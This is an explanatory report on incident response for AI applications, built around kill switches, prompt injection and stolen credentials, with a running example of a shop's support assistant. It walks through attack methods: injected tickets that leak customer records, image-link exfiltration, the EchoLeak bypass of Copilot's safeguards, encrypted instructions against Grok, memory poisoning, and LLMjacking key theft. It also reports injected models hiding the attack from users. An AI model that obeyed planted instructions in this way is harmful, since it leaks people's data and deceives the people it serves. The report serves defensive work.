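# Prompt injection and stolen credentials in AI applications: what a kill switch must respond to

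## What is an AI kill switch, and what does it switch off?

An AI kill switch is a control that a company builds in advance so it can disable an AI feature, or part of one, without releasing new software. Companies need one if they run LLM-integrated applications, which send text to a large language model (LLM) and use its reply to answer users or take actions. Examples include a shop's customer service chatbot and a tool that lets a firm's staff ask a model to search company files.

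Prompt injection and credential theft can each force the owner to use the kill switch within minutes. In prompt injection, text that the model reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. In credential theft, someone steals and uses a key or token that proves the application's identity.

In debates about AI systems escaping human control, "kill switch" also means a way to shut down an entire model or cut the power to the data centre where it runs. An application owner's switch is more limited. Most owners rent their model from a provider over the internet, so when one of them disables a feature, the model keeps running for the provider's other customers.

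### The parts of an LLM-integrated application

The AI in a product is made up of parts that can go wrong separately, and an owner who has planned for it can disable many of them separately. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, count the prompts, retrieval components, memory stores, tool interfaces, monitoring and human operators as part of the system, along with the model. Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and its partner agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand take a similar view of AI agents, which are systems that act without a person directing each step. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) lists an agent's parts as the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows.

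A shop might use an AI support assistant that reads customers' tickets (their written questions and complaints), looks up orders, issues refunds and sends email.

The model at the centre of the application is a program that repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text from the text so far until it has produced a reply. It only produces text, so ordinary code around it carries out actions such as moving money or sending an email. The shop's developer has written a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the application puts in front of every request: be polite, refund only recent orders, never discuss another customer. Retrieval fetches stored documents, such as the returns policy, and adds them to the text the model reads. Memory likewise adds notes from earlier conversations, so what one customer wrote in March may appear in a prompt in May.

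A tool is a function the model can call. The shop's assistant has tools for looking up an order, issuing a refund and sending an email. To call a tool, the model writes a line of text in an agreed format, and the application's code recognises it and runs the function. A connector links the application to an outside data source or service. The lookup tool, for example, uses a connector to the customer database.

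Credentials, which are secrets that prove identity to a service, connect these parts. The assistant holds two, an API key for the model provider and an OAuth token for the customer database. The API key is a long-lived string that lets anyone who has it run the model at the shop's expense. An OAuth token lets one application act in another on a user's behalf, usually with a limited scope and lifetime.

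The code attaches them to outgoing requests, so the model does not need to see either one. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise developers to put as few secrets as possible in prompts and to assume that an attacker may recover a prompt. According to ASD's ACSC, keys are easier to steal when organisations leave them unchanged for long periods, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. A thief with an agent's credential can carry out sensitive operations in the agent's name, without the guardrails on the agent's behaviour. The database cannot distinguish the shop's assistant from a stranger using its token.

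### One ordinary request

A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for the money back.

1. The application assembles a prompt from the system prompt, the ticket, the returns policy, any notes in memory about this customer and a description of the three tools. It sends the lot to the model provider along with the API key. The provider checks the key, runs the model and adds the cost to the shop's bill.
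2. The reply names the lookup tool and an order number. The application's code queries the customer database, presenting the OAuth token, and gets back the order: one kettle, 40 dollars, delivered four days ago.
3. The application sends everything to the model again, now with the order record attached. This time the reply names the refund tool and an amount. The code checks that the amount does not exceed the price of the order, then passes the refund to the shop's payment system.
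4. After a third call, the reply names the email tool and contains a short apology. The code sends it and closes the ticket.

No staff were involved. A stranger's words went into the same prompt as the shop's own instructions, and money moved because the code acted on the model's output. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. The harm an attacker could do with a malicious ticket therefore depends more on the tools the model can use, in this case refunds and email, than on the ticket itself.

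### Incidents and the stages of response

Security teams distinguish a weakness from the event in which it does damage. The standard American reference is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the third revision of Special Publication 800-61 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone could exploit or trigger by accident. It defines an incident as an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" information or a system without lawful authority, or that violates or is about to violate the law or a security policy.

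The shop has a vulnerability from the day the assistant goes live, because a ticket might steer it, and it has an incident once a ticket does. If a developer pastes the API key into a public web page, the shop's account is in danger at once. Because the definition includes the word "imminently", the shop can reasonably declare an incident then, before the first fraudulent bill arrives. Other cases are less clear. A jump in refunds may mean an attack or a bad batch of kettles, and somebody has to investigate to find out which.

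Incident response has five stages: prepare, detect, contain, eradicate and recover. The 2012 edition of the NIST guide presented similar stages as a cycle that a specialist team completed once per incident. Nelson and colleagues explain that incidents were relatively rare then, and a team could usually resolve one in a day or two. Incidents are now frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months. The third revision therefore organizes the work under the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, Respond includes containment and eradication, and Detect and Recover match the stages of the same name. Teams feed lessons back at every point instead of waiting until the end.

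For the shop, preparation means deciding who may turn the assistant off, building a way to do it, and keeping logs of what the assistant reads and does. Detection means noticing the odd refunds and working out that they are an attack. Containment stops the incident from doing further harm. Eradication removes its cause, for example by deleting a planted document, closing the attacker's account, or repairing the flaw that let them in. During recovery, the shop restores normal service and confirms that it works.

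A kill switch contains an incident and must be in place before the incident starts. It does not remove planted text or recover refunds. Nelson and colleagues suggest judging containment measures partly by how long they are meant to last. Their examples are an emergency workaround that must be removed within hours, a temporary workaround with a two-week limit, and a permanent solution. Disabling an assistant usually starts as an emergency workaround, but it may not remain one.

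### Feature flags and kill switches

The usual mechanism is a feature flag, a setting that turns a feature on or off while the software is running. In *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, Hodgson (2017) describes a program that checks the setting where the feature begins and then takes one of two paths. The shop's application would check a flag before every refund and issue the refund if the flag is on, or send the ticket to a queue for human staff if it is off. An operator can change the setting on an administration page, and the change applies from the next ticket without a programmer editing the code.

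Developers use most flags for routine purposes, such as hiding unfinished work, running experiments on a share of users or reserving features for paying customers. Hodgson calls a small group of long-lived flags "Kill Switches". These let operators turn off inessential functions when a system is under unusually heavy load. One such function is a home page's recommendations panel, which takes a lot of computing to generate.

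An AI kill switch uses the same mechanism to respond to an attacker rather than a crowd of shoppers. Two of Hodgson's requirements still apply. Operators must be able to flip the switch very quickly, which rules out anything that needs a new release. The application must also degrade gracefully, which for the shop means having a queue and people to answer it. A manager will hesitate to use a switch that leaves customers with no support.

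A flag can also apply to only some users. The program can check who is making a request before it chooses a path. Developers use this to test a new feature on colleagues while the public sees the old one. A flag can likewise turn the assistant off for one suspicious account and leave it on for the rest.

A flag, however, controls only the shop's own software. If a thief has copied the API key and is calling the provider from another computer, no setting in the shop's code can stop the calls. The shop has to revoke the key, which makes it invalid at the provider. Rotating the key also replaces it with a new one, so the legitimate application can keep working. A kill switch for an AI feature therefore needs both flags and a way to revoke credentials.

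### What "off" can mean

"Turn it off" is an ambiguous order. Each row below is a different thing the shop could do, with different effects.

| What the shop turns off | What stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| The whole assistant | Every reply and action by the assistant | Staff answer tickets by hand; a stolen key still works elsewhere |
| The refund tool | Refunds through the assistant | Lookups, email and ordinary answers |
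| The database connector | The assistant's access to customer records | General questions about delivery or returns |
| One user's session | That user's conversation | Everyone else's |
| The API key | Every model call that uses the key, the thief's and the shop's alike | The database and the tools, though the assistant is silent until it has a new key |
| The OAuth token | All access to the database with that token | Model calls, and answers that need no customer record |

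Published guidance is already this specific. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, a government body, matches measures to types of incident. These include disabling a connector or data source, disabling tools and revoking the credentials that connectors use. It also lists partial measures, such as switching to read-only tools, restricting the feature to fewer users and requiring a person to approve high-impact actions. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project, sorts containment by the application's design. It calls for isolating the session and resetting the memory if an assistant has memory, quarantining the data source if it uses retrieval, and disabling the tools if the application is an agent. Resetting the memory matters because a planted instruction saved there can outlast the conversation that introduced it.

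Narrow switches keep more of the business running, but they depend on the owner knowing where the attacker is. ASD's ACSC gives a hypothetical case similar to the shop's. A company's agent sorts support tickets and retrieves account information. An attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component, exploits permissions that the agent checked only at start-up, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Disabling the scheduling component would be a sensible first response, but it would not be enough once the attacker had reached the other agents.

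The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man also recommends that containment be reversible. Flags are easy to reverse, but revoking a credential is harder to undo because someone normally has to issue a new one and install it wherever the application used the old one.

### Why these two incidents call for a switch

Both kinds of incident keep doing harm until somebody intervenes. A malicious document in the shop's files can affect every request that retrieves it. A stolen key works until it expires or the shop revokes it, and an API key may not expire for a very long time.

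A patch is often not a quick solution. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can permanently prevent SQL injection by making the database treat the text strictly as data. Language models enforce no such boundary inside a prompt, and David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection in the same way. The shop can make a repeat less likely and limit its losses, but if it waits for a complete fix before stopping the refunds, it may wait indefinitely. Microsoft's *Incident response for AI* (2026) accordingly puts containment before investigation and lists disabling a feature as one way to contain an incident. The slower repair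 of the underlying system comes later.

The direct remedy for a stolen key is to revoke it. Finding out how the key leaked and what the thief did with it can take much longer, and if the leak is still open, the replacement key can be stolen the same way.

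## How does a prompt injection become an incident?

A prompt injection begins as instructions in a ticket, an email or a web page. It becomes an incident when the model follows them and the application acts on the model's reply.

### Instructions and data arrive together

A model reads the shop's instructions and the customer's ticket as one sequence of tokens, which are short fragments of text. The developer can put labels between them, but the labels are only more tokens. As David C explains, the model has no separate way of handling instructions and data. Developers can train a model to favour the system prompt over the ticket, which makes an attack less likely to work, but a well-worded ticket may still get the model to follow the attacker's instructions.

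Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, named the problem "prompt injection" in September 2022. In the direct form, the user types something that overrides the developer's instructions. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) credits Greshake and colleagues with demonstrating the indirect form in 2023, when hidden text on a web page made a chatbot override its rules. An indirect attacker needs no access to the chatbot, only a way to put text where the chatbot will read it. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate for interview.

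Both forms differ from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety policies. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang treat jailbreaking as one possible goal of an injection, alongside stealing data and misusing tools. The shop's attacker may never ask for anything a safety policy forbids, because looking up an order and sending an email are routine tasks for the assistant.

Prompts have no equivalent of the parameterised query, the standard defence against SQL injection. In a parameterised query, the developer fixes the database command in advance, leaves placeholders in it and sends the customer's text separately to fill them. People who know web security often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, but David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a similar defence for prompts.

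Other specialists still find the comparison with SQL injection useful. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, put the two attacks in one family, although the standard catalogue of software weaknesses lists prompt injection (CWE-1427) and SQL injection (CWE-89) separately. In both attacks, a stranger's text ends up acting as a command. The comparison therefore describes the flaw well enough but misleads about the remedy, so there is little conflict between the two views.

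David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges manages to steer. On this view, the shop should assume that anyone who can write a ticket may be able to use every tool the assistant has, and should limit those tools with ordinary code. Blocking known attack phrases helps little because an attacker can always reword them.

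### From a ticket to a data leak

Suppose an attacker buys a kettle and files a complaint about it. Below the complaint, the attacker adds a paragraph that looks like a notice from the shop's fraud team, with instructions to include the records of three other orders, listed by number, in the reply for verification.

1. The application puts the whole ticket into the prompt, between the shop's own instructions and the returns policy. No code examines what the ticket asks for.
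2. The model's reply names the lookup tool and the first of the three order numbers. The application runs the lookup with its OAuth token. The token is valid, so the database returns a stranger's name, address and purchases. The same happens with the other two.
3. The application adds the three records to the prompt and calls the model again.
4. The reply names the email tool, with the attacker's address and a polite message that contains the records. The application sends it and closes the ticket.

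The incident had begun by the second step, when the application fetched records for someone who had no right to them. By the fourth step the data was gone, and a kill switch could not recover it. The log shows three lookups and an email, which look normal unless somebody checks whose orders they were.

Stealing money would have been harder. The shop's code caps each refund at the price of the order, so it would block a 5,000-dollar refund for a 40-dollar kettle even if an attacker's ticket tricked the model into issuing one. The cap does not stop an undeserved 40-dollar refund, though, and the attacker can repeat that.

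This was a direct injection, because the attacker was also the customer. It becomes indirect if the attacker puts the same paragraph in a product review that the assistant retrieves. An honest customer's question then triggers the injection, and the log shows that customer's account. An attacker can also use an injection to target the application's own keys, which turns the attack into credential theft.

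An assistant can leak data even without an email tool. Many chat windows display the model's replies with formatting, links and images. If a reply contains an image, the browser requests it from the address in the reply, and that address can include extra text at the end. If an attacker gets the model to put a customer's details in the address of an image on the attacker's server, the browser sends those details to the server, which records them in its log.

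### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Willison, commenting on Ravia's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025), calls the combination behind such thefts the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker may have written, and a way to send data out. Such a theft needs all three. The shop's assistant has them because of its database connector, its tickets and its email tool.

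The route by which data leaves is the hardest of these to find, since it may be a feature that nobody thinks of as sending anything. Willison (2026) describes two cases. In the first, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let agents email the user's own inbox without approval, and the inbox displayed images in those messages, which could leak data to an outsider. In the second, researchers extracted a user's name, home city and employer from Anthropic's assistant Claude. Anthropic fixed this by stopping Claude's page-fetching tool from following links it found in the pages it fetched.

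The trifecta describes data theft, but some injections don't need all three of its elements. An attacker needs only a ticket and the refund tool to get an undeserved refund. An owner who has removed every outgoing channel may therefore have stopped the leaks but still be losing money to such refunds.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mailboxes, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. Only employees can use it, but anyone can email them. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, used this fact to build an attack they called EchoLeak. The public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

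The attacker sends one email, which the employee does not have to open. Later, the employee asks Copilot about something else, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. The email's instructions lead Copilot to take the most sensitive item from its prompt and put it in the address of an image. When the employee's browser loads the image, it sends the secret out as part of the address. Ravia, who heads the research team (now called Cato AI Labs), says this could expose anything in Copilot's prompt, including the chat history and any retrieved files.

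Microsoft had expected attacks of this general kind and had built several safeguards. The email had to get past each one.

| Safeguard | What it was for | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | To keep emails with instructions for an AI away from the model | The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI or Copilot |
| Link removal | To delete outside links and images from Copilot's answers | The filter missed a second way of writing them, in which the address stands on a separate line |
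| List of approved sites in the browser | To stop the page loading images from unknown servers | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch any outside address on request |
| References to sources | To show the employee which messages an answer used | The email told its reader never to refer to it, for compliance reasons |

The researchers improved the attack in stages. They started with an ordinary link, which the employee had to click. An image needed no click, but the browser blocked it because it didn't come from an approved site. They first got around this restriction through SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, but that version worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then used Teams, which required no invitation.

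Ravia's team also had to make sure Copilot would retrieve the email. Retrieval systems look for documents close in meaning to the question, so a short email about one subject would rarely surface. The team instead wrote a long email with sections presented as guides to staff induction, personnel questions and leave of absence, and repeated the instructions in every section. An employee who asked about any of these subjects could set off the attack.

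Reddy and Gujral, who worked from public reports and did not reproduce the attack, date the first repairs to April 2025 and the full fix to May. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips the overlooked kind of link and embedded images from incoming outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of some of Copilot's answers. As far as Ravia knows, no setting available to a customer's administrators would have prevented the attack during the roughly four months before the fix.

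Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no customers who had data stolen this way. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its type, though only the product was real-world, since the attackers were researchers. Willison saw it as an extended version of a data theft already demonstrated in a dozen products. Ravia claims it was new in that it needed no particular action by the victim and put no limit on which data could leak.

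Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* describes a later Copilot flaw that also let an outsider obtain information. Microsoft again fixed the flaw on its own servers.

### A theft that filters could not read

In EchoLeak, the injection classifier missed an attack written in readable text in an email. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes an attack that encryption hides from such a filter. The security company put encrypted instructions on a web page and asked Grok, xAI's assistant, to summarise the page. A filter that scans text would find only scrambled characters, but Grok decrypted the instructions by running code. The model then received them as the output of its own program, which it treated as more trustworthy than text from a stranger's page.

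Grok then opened a web address that sent the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and messages from the conversation to a server the researchers controlled. The user had not clicked anything and saw no warning.

Adversa AI told xAI about the attack on 3 June 2026. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and the attack still worked eleven weeks later, on 19 August. Adversa AI has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells a product that blocks such attacks. However, Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) also reported that Grok was still leaking the data at publication. It also mentions a separate demonstration that week in which researchers got Microsoft 365 Copilot to reveal a password from a user's inbox.

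A related technique, which Adversa AI used to get forbidden content out of Google's Gemini, worked much less often in August than in June. Adversa AI could not tell whether Google had changed its filters or the model. An application owner who rents a model has the same problem, because the provider may fix or introduce a vulnerability without the owner changing anything.

### What outlasts the session

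Ending the conversation stops some injections. Others leave text behind that the application will read again.

One such place is the assistant's memory. In what Microsoft calls memory poisoning, an outsider gets an instruction or a false "fact" into that memory, and the assistant then treats it as the user's own preference. Microsoft gives the hypothetical example of a finance director who clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog. The button opens the director's assistant with a prewritten request that includes an instruction to remember a certain supplier as the best. Weeks later, the director asks for a comparison of suppliers, and the assistant confidently recommends that one. In the shop, a ticket might cause the assistant to save a note that this customer never has to prove damage, and the application would add the note to the customer's later tickets.

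Besides biasing an answer, the planted memory may be part of an attack that steals data. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a security researcher's account of a conference talk, describes combining persistence in memory with data theft in Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft has since patched the flaws, which it tracks as CVE-2026-24299.

Configuration files can have the same effect. Many coding assistants read a file of standing instructions from the project folder whenever they start. If an injection gets the assistant to add a line to that file, the assistant reads the attacker's text at the start of every later session, and colleagues who share the project may receive it too.

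An attacker can also leave the text in a document and wait. The EchoLeak email would have stayed in the mailbox until someone asked a suitable question, and it could have triggered the attack more than once. The same is true of a poisoned manual from a supplier in the shop's files. An owner who checks only the hour when the harm began may miss text that has been there for months.

### How often attacks succeed

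*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with a $40,000 prize pool. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Over three weeks, participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. In each scenario, an agent had an ordinary task, such as checking an inbox for urgent messages, and the participant wrote one piece of what the agent would read, such as a marketing email.

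To succeed, a participant had to make the agent take a specified harmful action, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to give the user no hint of what had happened. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the answer.

The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. The success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Attempts succeeded 4.8% of the time against tool-calling agents like the shop's assistant, 3.1% against agents that operate a computer screen, and 2.5% against coding agents.

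These figures could overstate or understate the risk. Participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Few real attackers would know as much, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But the rates also exclude harmful actions that the model's answer revealed, and a shop that has just refunded a thief gains little from being told afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate. In roughly half of those cases, its answer gave the attack away or failed the grading for some other reason.

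The models date from late 2025, and some newer ones resist attacks better. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

Later tests show how much a rate depends on the method. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, found that attacks compromised 19.6% of runs on average across the models it covered. The rate was 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview and 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had a rate of 1.3% in the competition. Claude Haiku 4.5 also completed fewer INFUSE tasks under attack, 52.6% compared with 75.0% without attacks. For the shop, many failed injections could still leave many honest tickets unresolved.

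*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (November 2026) tested attacks hidden in documents. They succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% against the older GPT-4o and more than 83% against three small models that anyone can download. Against Claude Sonnet 5, planted text that tried to override the model's instructions never worked and attempts to extract data worked 2% of the time, so most of the successful attacks were of other kinds. Attacks that tried to make GPT-4o falsify content succeeded every time.

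Developers now test for injection before they release a model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers injection tests by the company and by Gray Swan. An application owner has to look for those results specifically, because the headline safety figure in such a report usually measures something else. Reflection AI reports in its summary that Beam refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests. That figure covers users who ask for something harmful, not a planted request for an order record like the one in the shop's ticket.

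### Why a low rate still leads to incidents

If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| 0.5% (lowest in the competition) | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
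| 8.5% (highest in the competition) | 58.9% | 99.99% | Almost 100% |

At the lowest rate in the competition, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success after about 139 attempts. Making the model ten times more resistant raises that number to nearly 1,400. This helps, but sending 1,400 tickets takes very little effort. The n in the formula counts only malicious tickets, so a busy shop with few attackers may be safer than a small one that someone has targeted.

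The formula assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success, which the competition supports only roughly. Successes against each model rose more or less in line with attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. But the rate is an average over easy and hard targets. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and never in the other 24. An application that resembles one of those 24 may go unbroken far longer than the table suggests, and one that resembles the other 13 may be broken sooner.

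Real attackers can also reuse an attack that has worked. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. If an attack works 50% of the time, at least one of two attempts will succeed 75% of the time. Attacks can also work on other models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the others. One template, which told the model that it was inside a simulation, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes.

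Attackers can now automate the search with a program that can keep trying for as long as the shop accepts tickets, whereas a person might give up after fifty. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) set groups of AI agents to write injections and share their results on a leaderboard. Agents running on Gemini 4 Argon, the most effective attacker, consulted the leaderboard more often than those on weaker models and were better at rewording injections to look innocent.

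### Attacks in the wild

There is much less evidence from live systems than from tests. Microsoft reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts meant to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and law. All were real businesses trying to promote themselves, and one sold security products. Free tools generate the links, so a marketing department can make them without technical skill.

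Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many succeeded, and it reports that some techniques no longer work on Copilot. Its search looked for words such as "remember" and "trusted source", so it would have missed an email like EchoLeak's, which aimed to steal data.

EchoLeak, the Grok attack and ShadowLeak were all researchers' demonstrations. ShadowLeak used hidden text in an email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research feature send out data from a Gmail inbox. Researchers reported it in June 2025, OpenAI fixed it in early August, and there is no public evidence of victims.

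That reassurance is limited because these attacks leave few traces. EchoLeak included an instruction to Copilot not to mention the email. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that ShadowLeak's outgoing request came from the provider's servers, so the victim's employer might have found no record of it on its own computers. An owner can look for attacks only if the application logs what the model read and which tools it called. David C expects most attackers to need several tries before an injection works, so a run of failed tool calls may be the first visible sign of an attack.

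## How are credentials for AI services stolen, and what is done with them?

An attacker who injects a prompt has to work through the shop's assistant, within whatever limits the shop's code sets. A thief with one of the assistant's credentials can bypass the assistant, so the shop's cap on refunds doesn't apply and its application logs don't record what the thief does.

Thieves often steal credentials to run AI models on the victim's account, which is called LLMjacking. Providers bill by use and the best models are expensive, so a thief with a stolen key can use them at the victim's expense. Some of the same credentials also give the thief access to the victim's data or a base for attacking other companies.

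### What each credential lets a thief do

Larger applications often have credentials beyond an API key and an OAuth token like the shop's. Many companies rent models through their existing account with a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft, which also rents them computers and storage. Amazon's service for this is called Bedrock. Others send their model calls through a gateway, a program that sits between the company's applications and several model providers. The gateway holds the providers' keys and gives each application its own key.

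| Credential | What a thief can do with it | What may limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Model-provider API key | Run models at the owner's expense and, with some providers, read files the owner has stored there | A spending cap, or a limit on which models the key can call |
| Cloud account key | Anything the account's permissions allow, such as running models, copying stored data or creating more keys | Narrow permissions |
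| OAuth token for a connector | Read or change records in the connected service in the application's name | The token's scope and expiry date |
| An application's key to a gateway | Run models from any provider the gateway lets that application use | Limits set in the gateway for that key |
| Administrator's access to a gateway | Use, and perhaps copy, the keys of every provider | Little, until the owner replaces all of them |

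A company with no AI features can still get an AI bill if someone steals a key to its cloud account. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026), a security engineer's summary of Google's research, reports that in several incidents the victim had never turned on the AI service. The attackers used stolen keys to turn it on, then ran up charges within minutes or hours.

OAuth tokens usually expire, but the application that uses them often has a longer-lived secret, a kind of password for requesting new tokens. A thief who has this secret can request another token when the old one expires. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reports that attackers have searched GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, for these secrets. Thieves can also take tokens from a supplier that holds them for many customers, as happened in 2025 to companies that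 used Salesloft's Drift chat tool.

Unit 42, the incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which sells a gateway, recommends using one so that developers don't need to keep provider keys on their own machines. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google's investigators have seen attackers look for flaws in this kind of routing software to gain wider access. Both can be right, because a gateway leaves fewer places for a key to leak from, but a break-in at the gateway harms the owner far more than the loss of one key.

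### How credentials leak

The simplest way for a key to leak is through public code. A developer writes the key into a program to get it working and later publishes the program on GitHub. Deleting the key in the next version doesn't help much, because the site keeps the earlier versions. One group that Google tracked collected companies' AI keys from public GitHub pages.

Attackers can also plant code that collects keys. Unit 42 describes poisoned packages on npm, a public library of reusable JavaScript code. Installing one runs a program that steals credentials from the developer's machine and infects the other packages that developer publishes, so the theft spreads to people who install those. Unit 42 thinks the keys taken in two such campaigns, Shai-Hulud and Miasma, could supply resellers for years.

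Ordinary web pages leak keys too. A web page usually includes JavaScript that runs in the visitor's browser, where anyone can read it. Before publishing a site, developers run a build tool that packs many files into a few large ones. If a developer has mistakenly marked a setting that holds a secret key as public, the tool includes the key in those files.

*Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) searched about ten million popular websites for such keys, using records of everything a browser loaded from each home page in September 2025. A scanning program found about two million strings that looked like credentials. The researchers then tested credentials for 14 services by sending harmless requests, and 1,748 still worked. Of these, 181 were for OpenAI, 283 for Amazon's cloud and 73 for Microsoft's. The owners included major banks and providers of national infrastructure.

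A check of the developer's source code would have missed most of the leaks. Of the keys that Demir and colleagues found in JavaScript, 62% appeared only in the packed files that the build tool produced, and another 16% came from other companies' scripts. One supplier's mistake can therefore appear on many sites, which helps to explain how 283 Amazon keys turned up on 4,693 websites.

The total is a minimum because the researchers checked only home pages and tested only 14 of the 557 types of credential the scanner recognised. Only one of the 14 types came from a specialist AI company, OpenAI. The scanner found 1,037 strings in the format of an OpenAI key, but most no longer worked because somebody had already revoked or replaced the key.

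The working keys had been public for 12 months on average. Demir and colleagues emailed the owners, and about half of the exposed credentials disappeared within two weeks. An owner who takes a key off a page must also revoke it.

Credentials also leak from applications built to demonstrate AI models. Sites such as Hugging Face host and run these small applications for developers. Many run from container images, which are packages holding a program and everything it needs to run. Anyone who gets a copy of an image also gets any key left in it. Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Space is My Zone*, scanned the code, images and descriptions of 972,546 applications on three such sites and found thousands that leaked credentials.

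In 936 of those applications, the developers had followed the site's official advice on storing secrets, but the program could still print the secret into a log that anyone could read. Gu and colleagues describe these as potential leaks, and hand checks of a sample confirmed many of them. Following a hosting service's instructions is therefore not enough to keep an application's secrets safe, and logs need the same protection as code.

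Attackers don't need to steal a key when a server's owner has connected it to the internet without requiring a password. Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes a campaign against such AI servers. Common targets were Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, and servers that accept requests in OpenAI's format. Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day. If an open server is a gateway to other AI providers, an outsider can spend the owner's money with all of them without seeing the keys.

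Other thieves trick people into handing over their credentials. A group that Google calls UNC6993 ran a web page that posed as a portal for joining a group of AI users. According to David, it persuaded visitors to paste in a token from the real AI service. The service issues that token after login, so the thieves needed neither the password nor the extra code that many services send to a phone. Unit 42 adds that criminals can buy access to developers' accounts on underground markets, from sellers who obtained it through phishing or malicious software. With a privileged account, the buyer can create new keys, remove billing limits and turn off the alerts that would have warned the owner.

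Investigated thefts are better evidence of how thieves get credentials than counts of leaked keys, which show only where credentials are exposed. David reports that in Google's cases, attackers usually got in with a stolen or exposed cloud credential, a category that includes account keys, keys for software accounts, GitHub access tokens and live login sessions. A company that protects only its AI keys leaves most of these credentials unprotected.

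### From a leaked key to somebody else's bill

LLMjacking is at least two years old. In *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024), the cloud security company Sysdig describes several months of watching attackers use Bedrock. They usually made a few hundred requests a day, but on 11 July 2024 they made 61,000 in three hours. Sysdig thought attackers were already using their stolen access to models to improve their tools.

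Criminals in this trade have since specialized, and Google distinguishes those who break in from those who resell the access. A theft now proceeds roughly as follows. Suppose one of the shop's developers has left the model-provider key in a file on a public web server.

1. **Find.** A program visits the server and asks for files by name, from a list of places where developers tend to keep keys. The security blogger hrbrmstr, in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, recorded such a list. It covered the settings files of several AI coding assistants as well as the usual files for cloud keys. The program also posed as the web crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, presumably because site owners tend to let those through.
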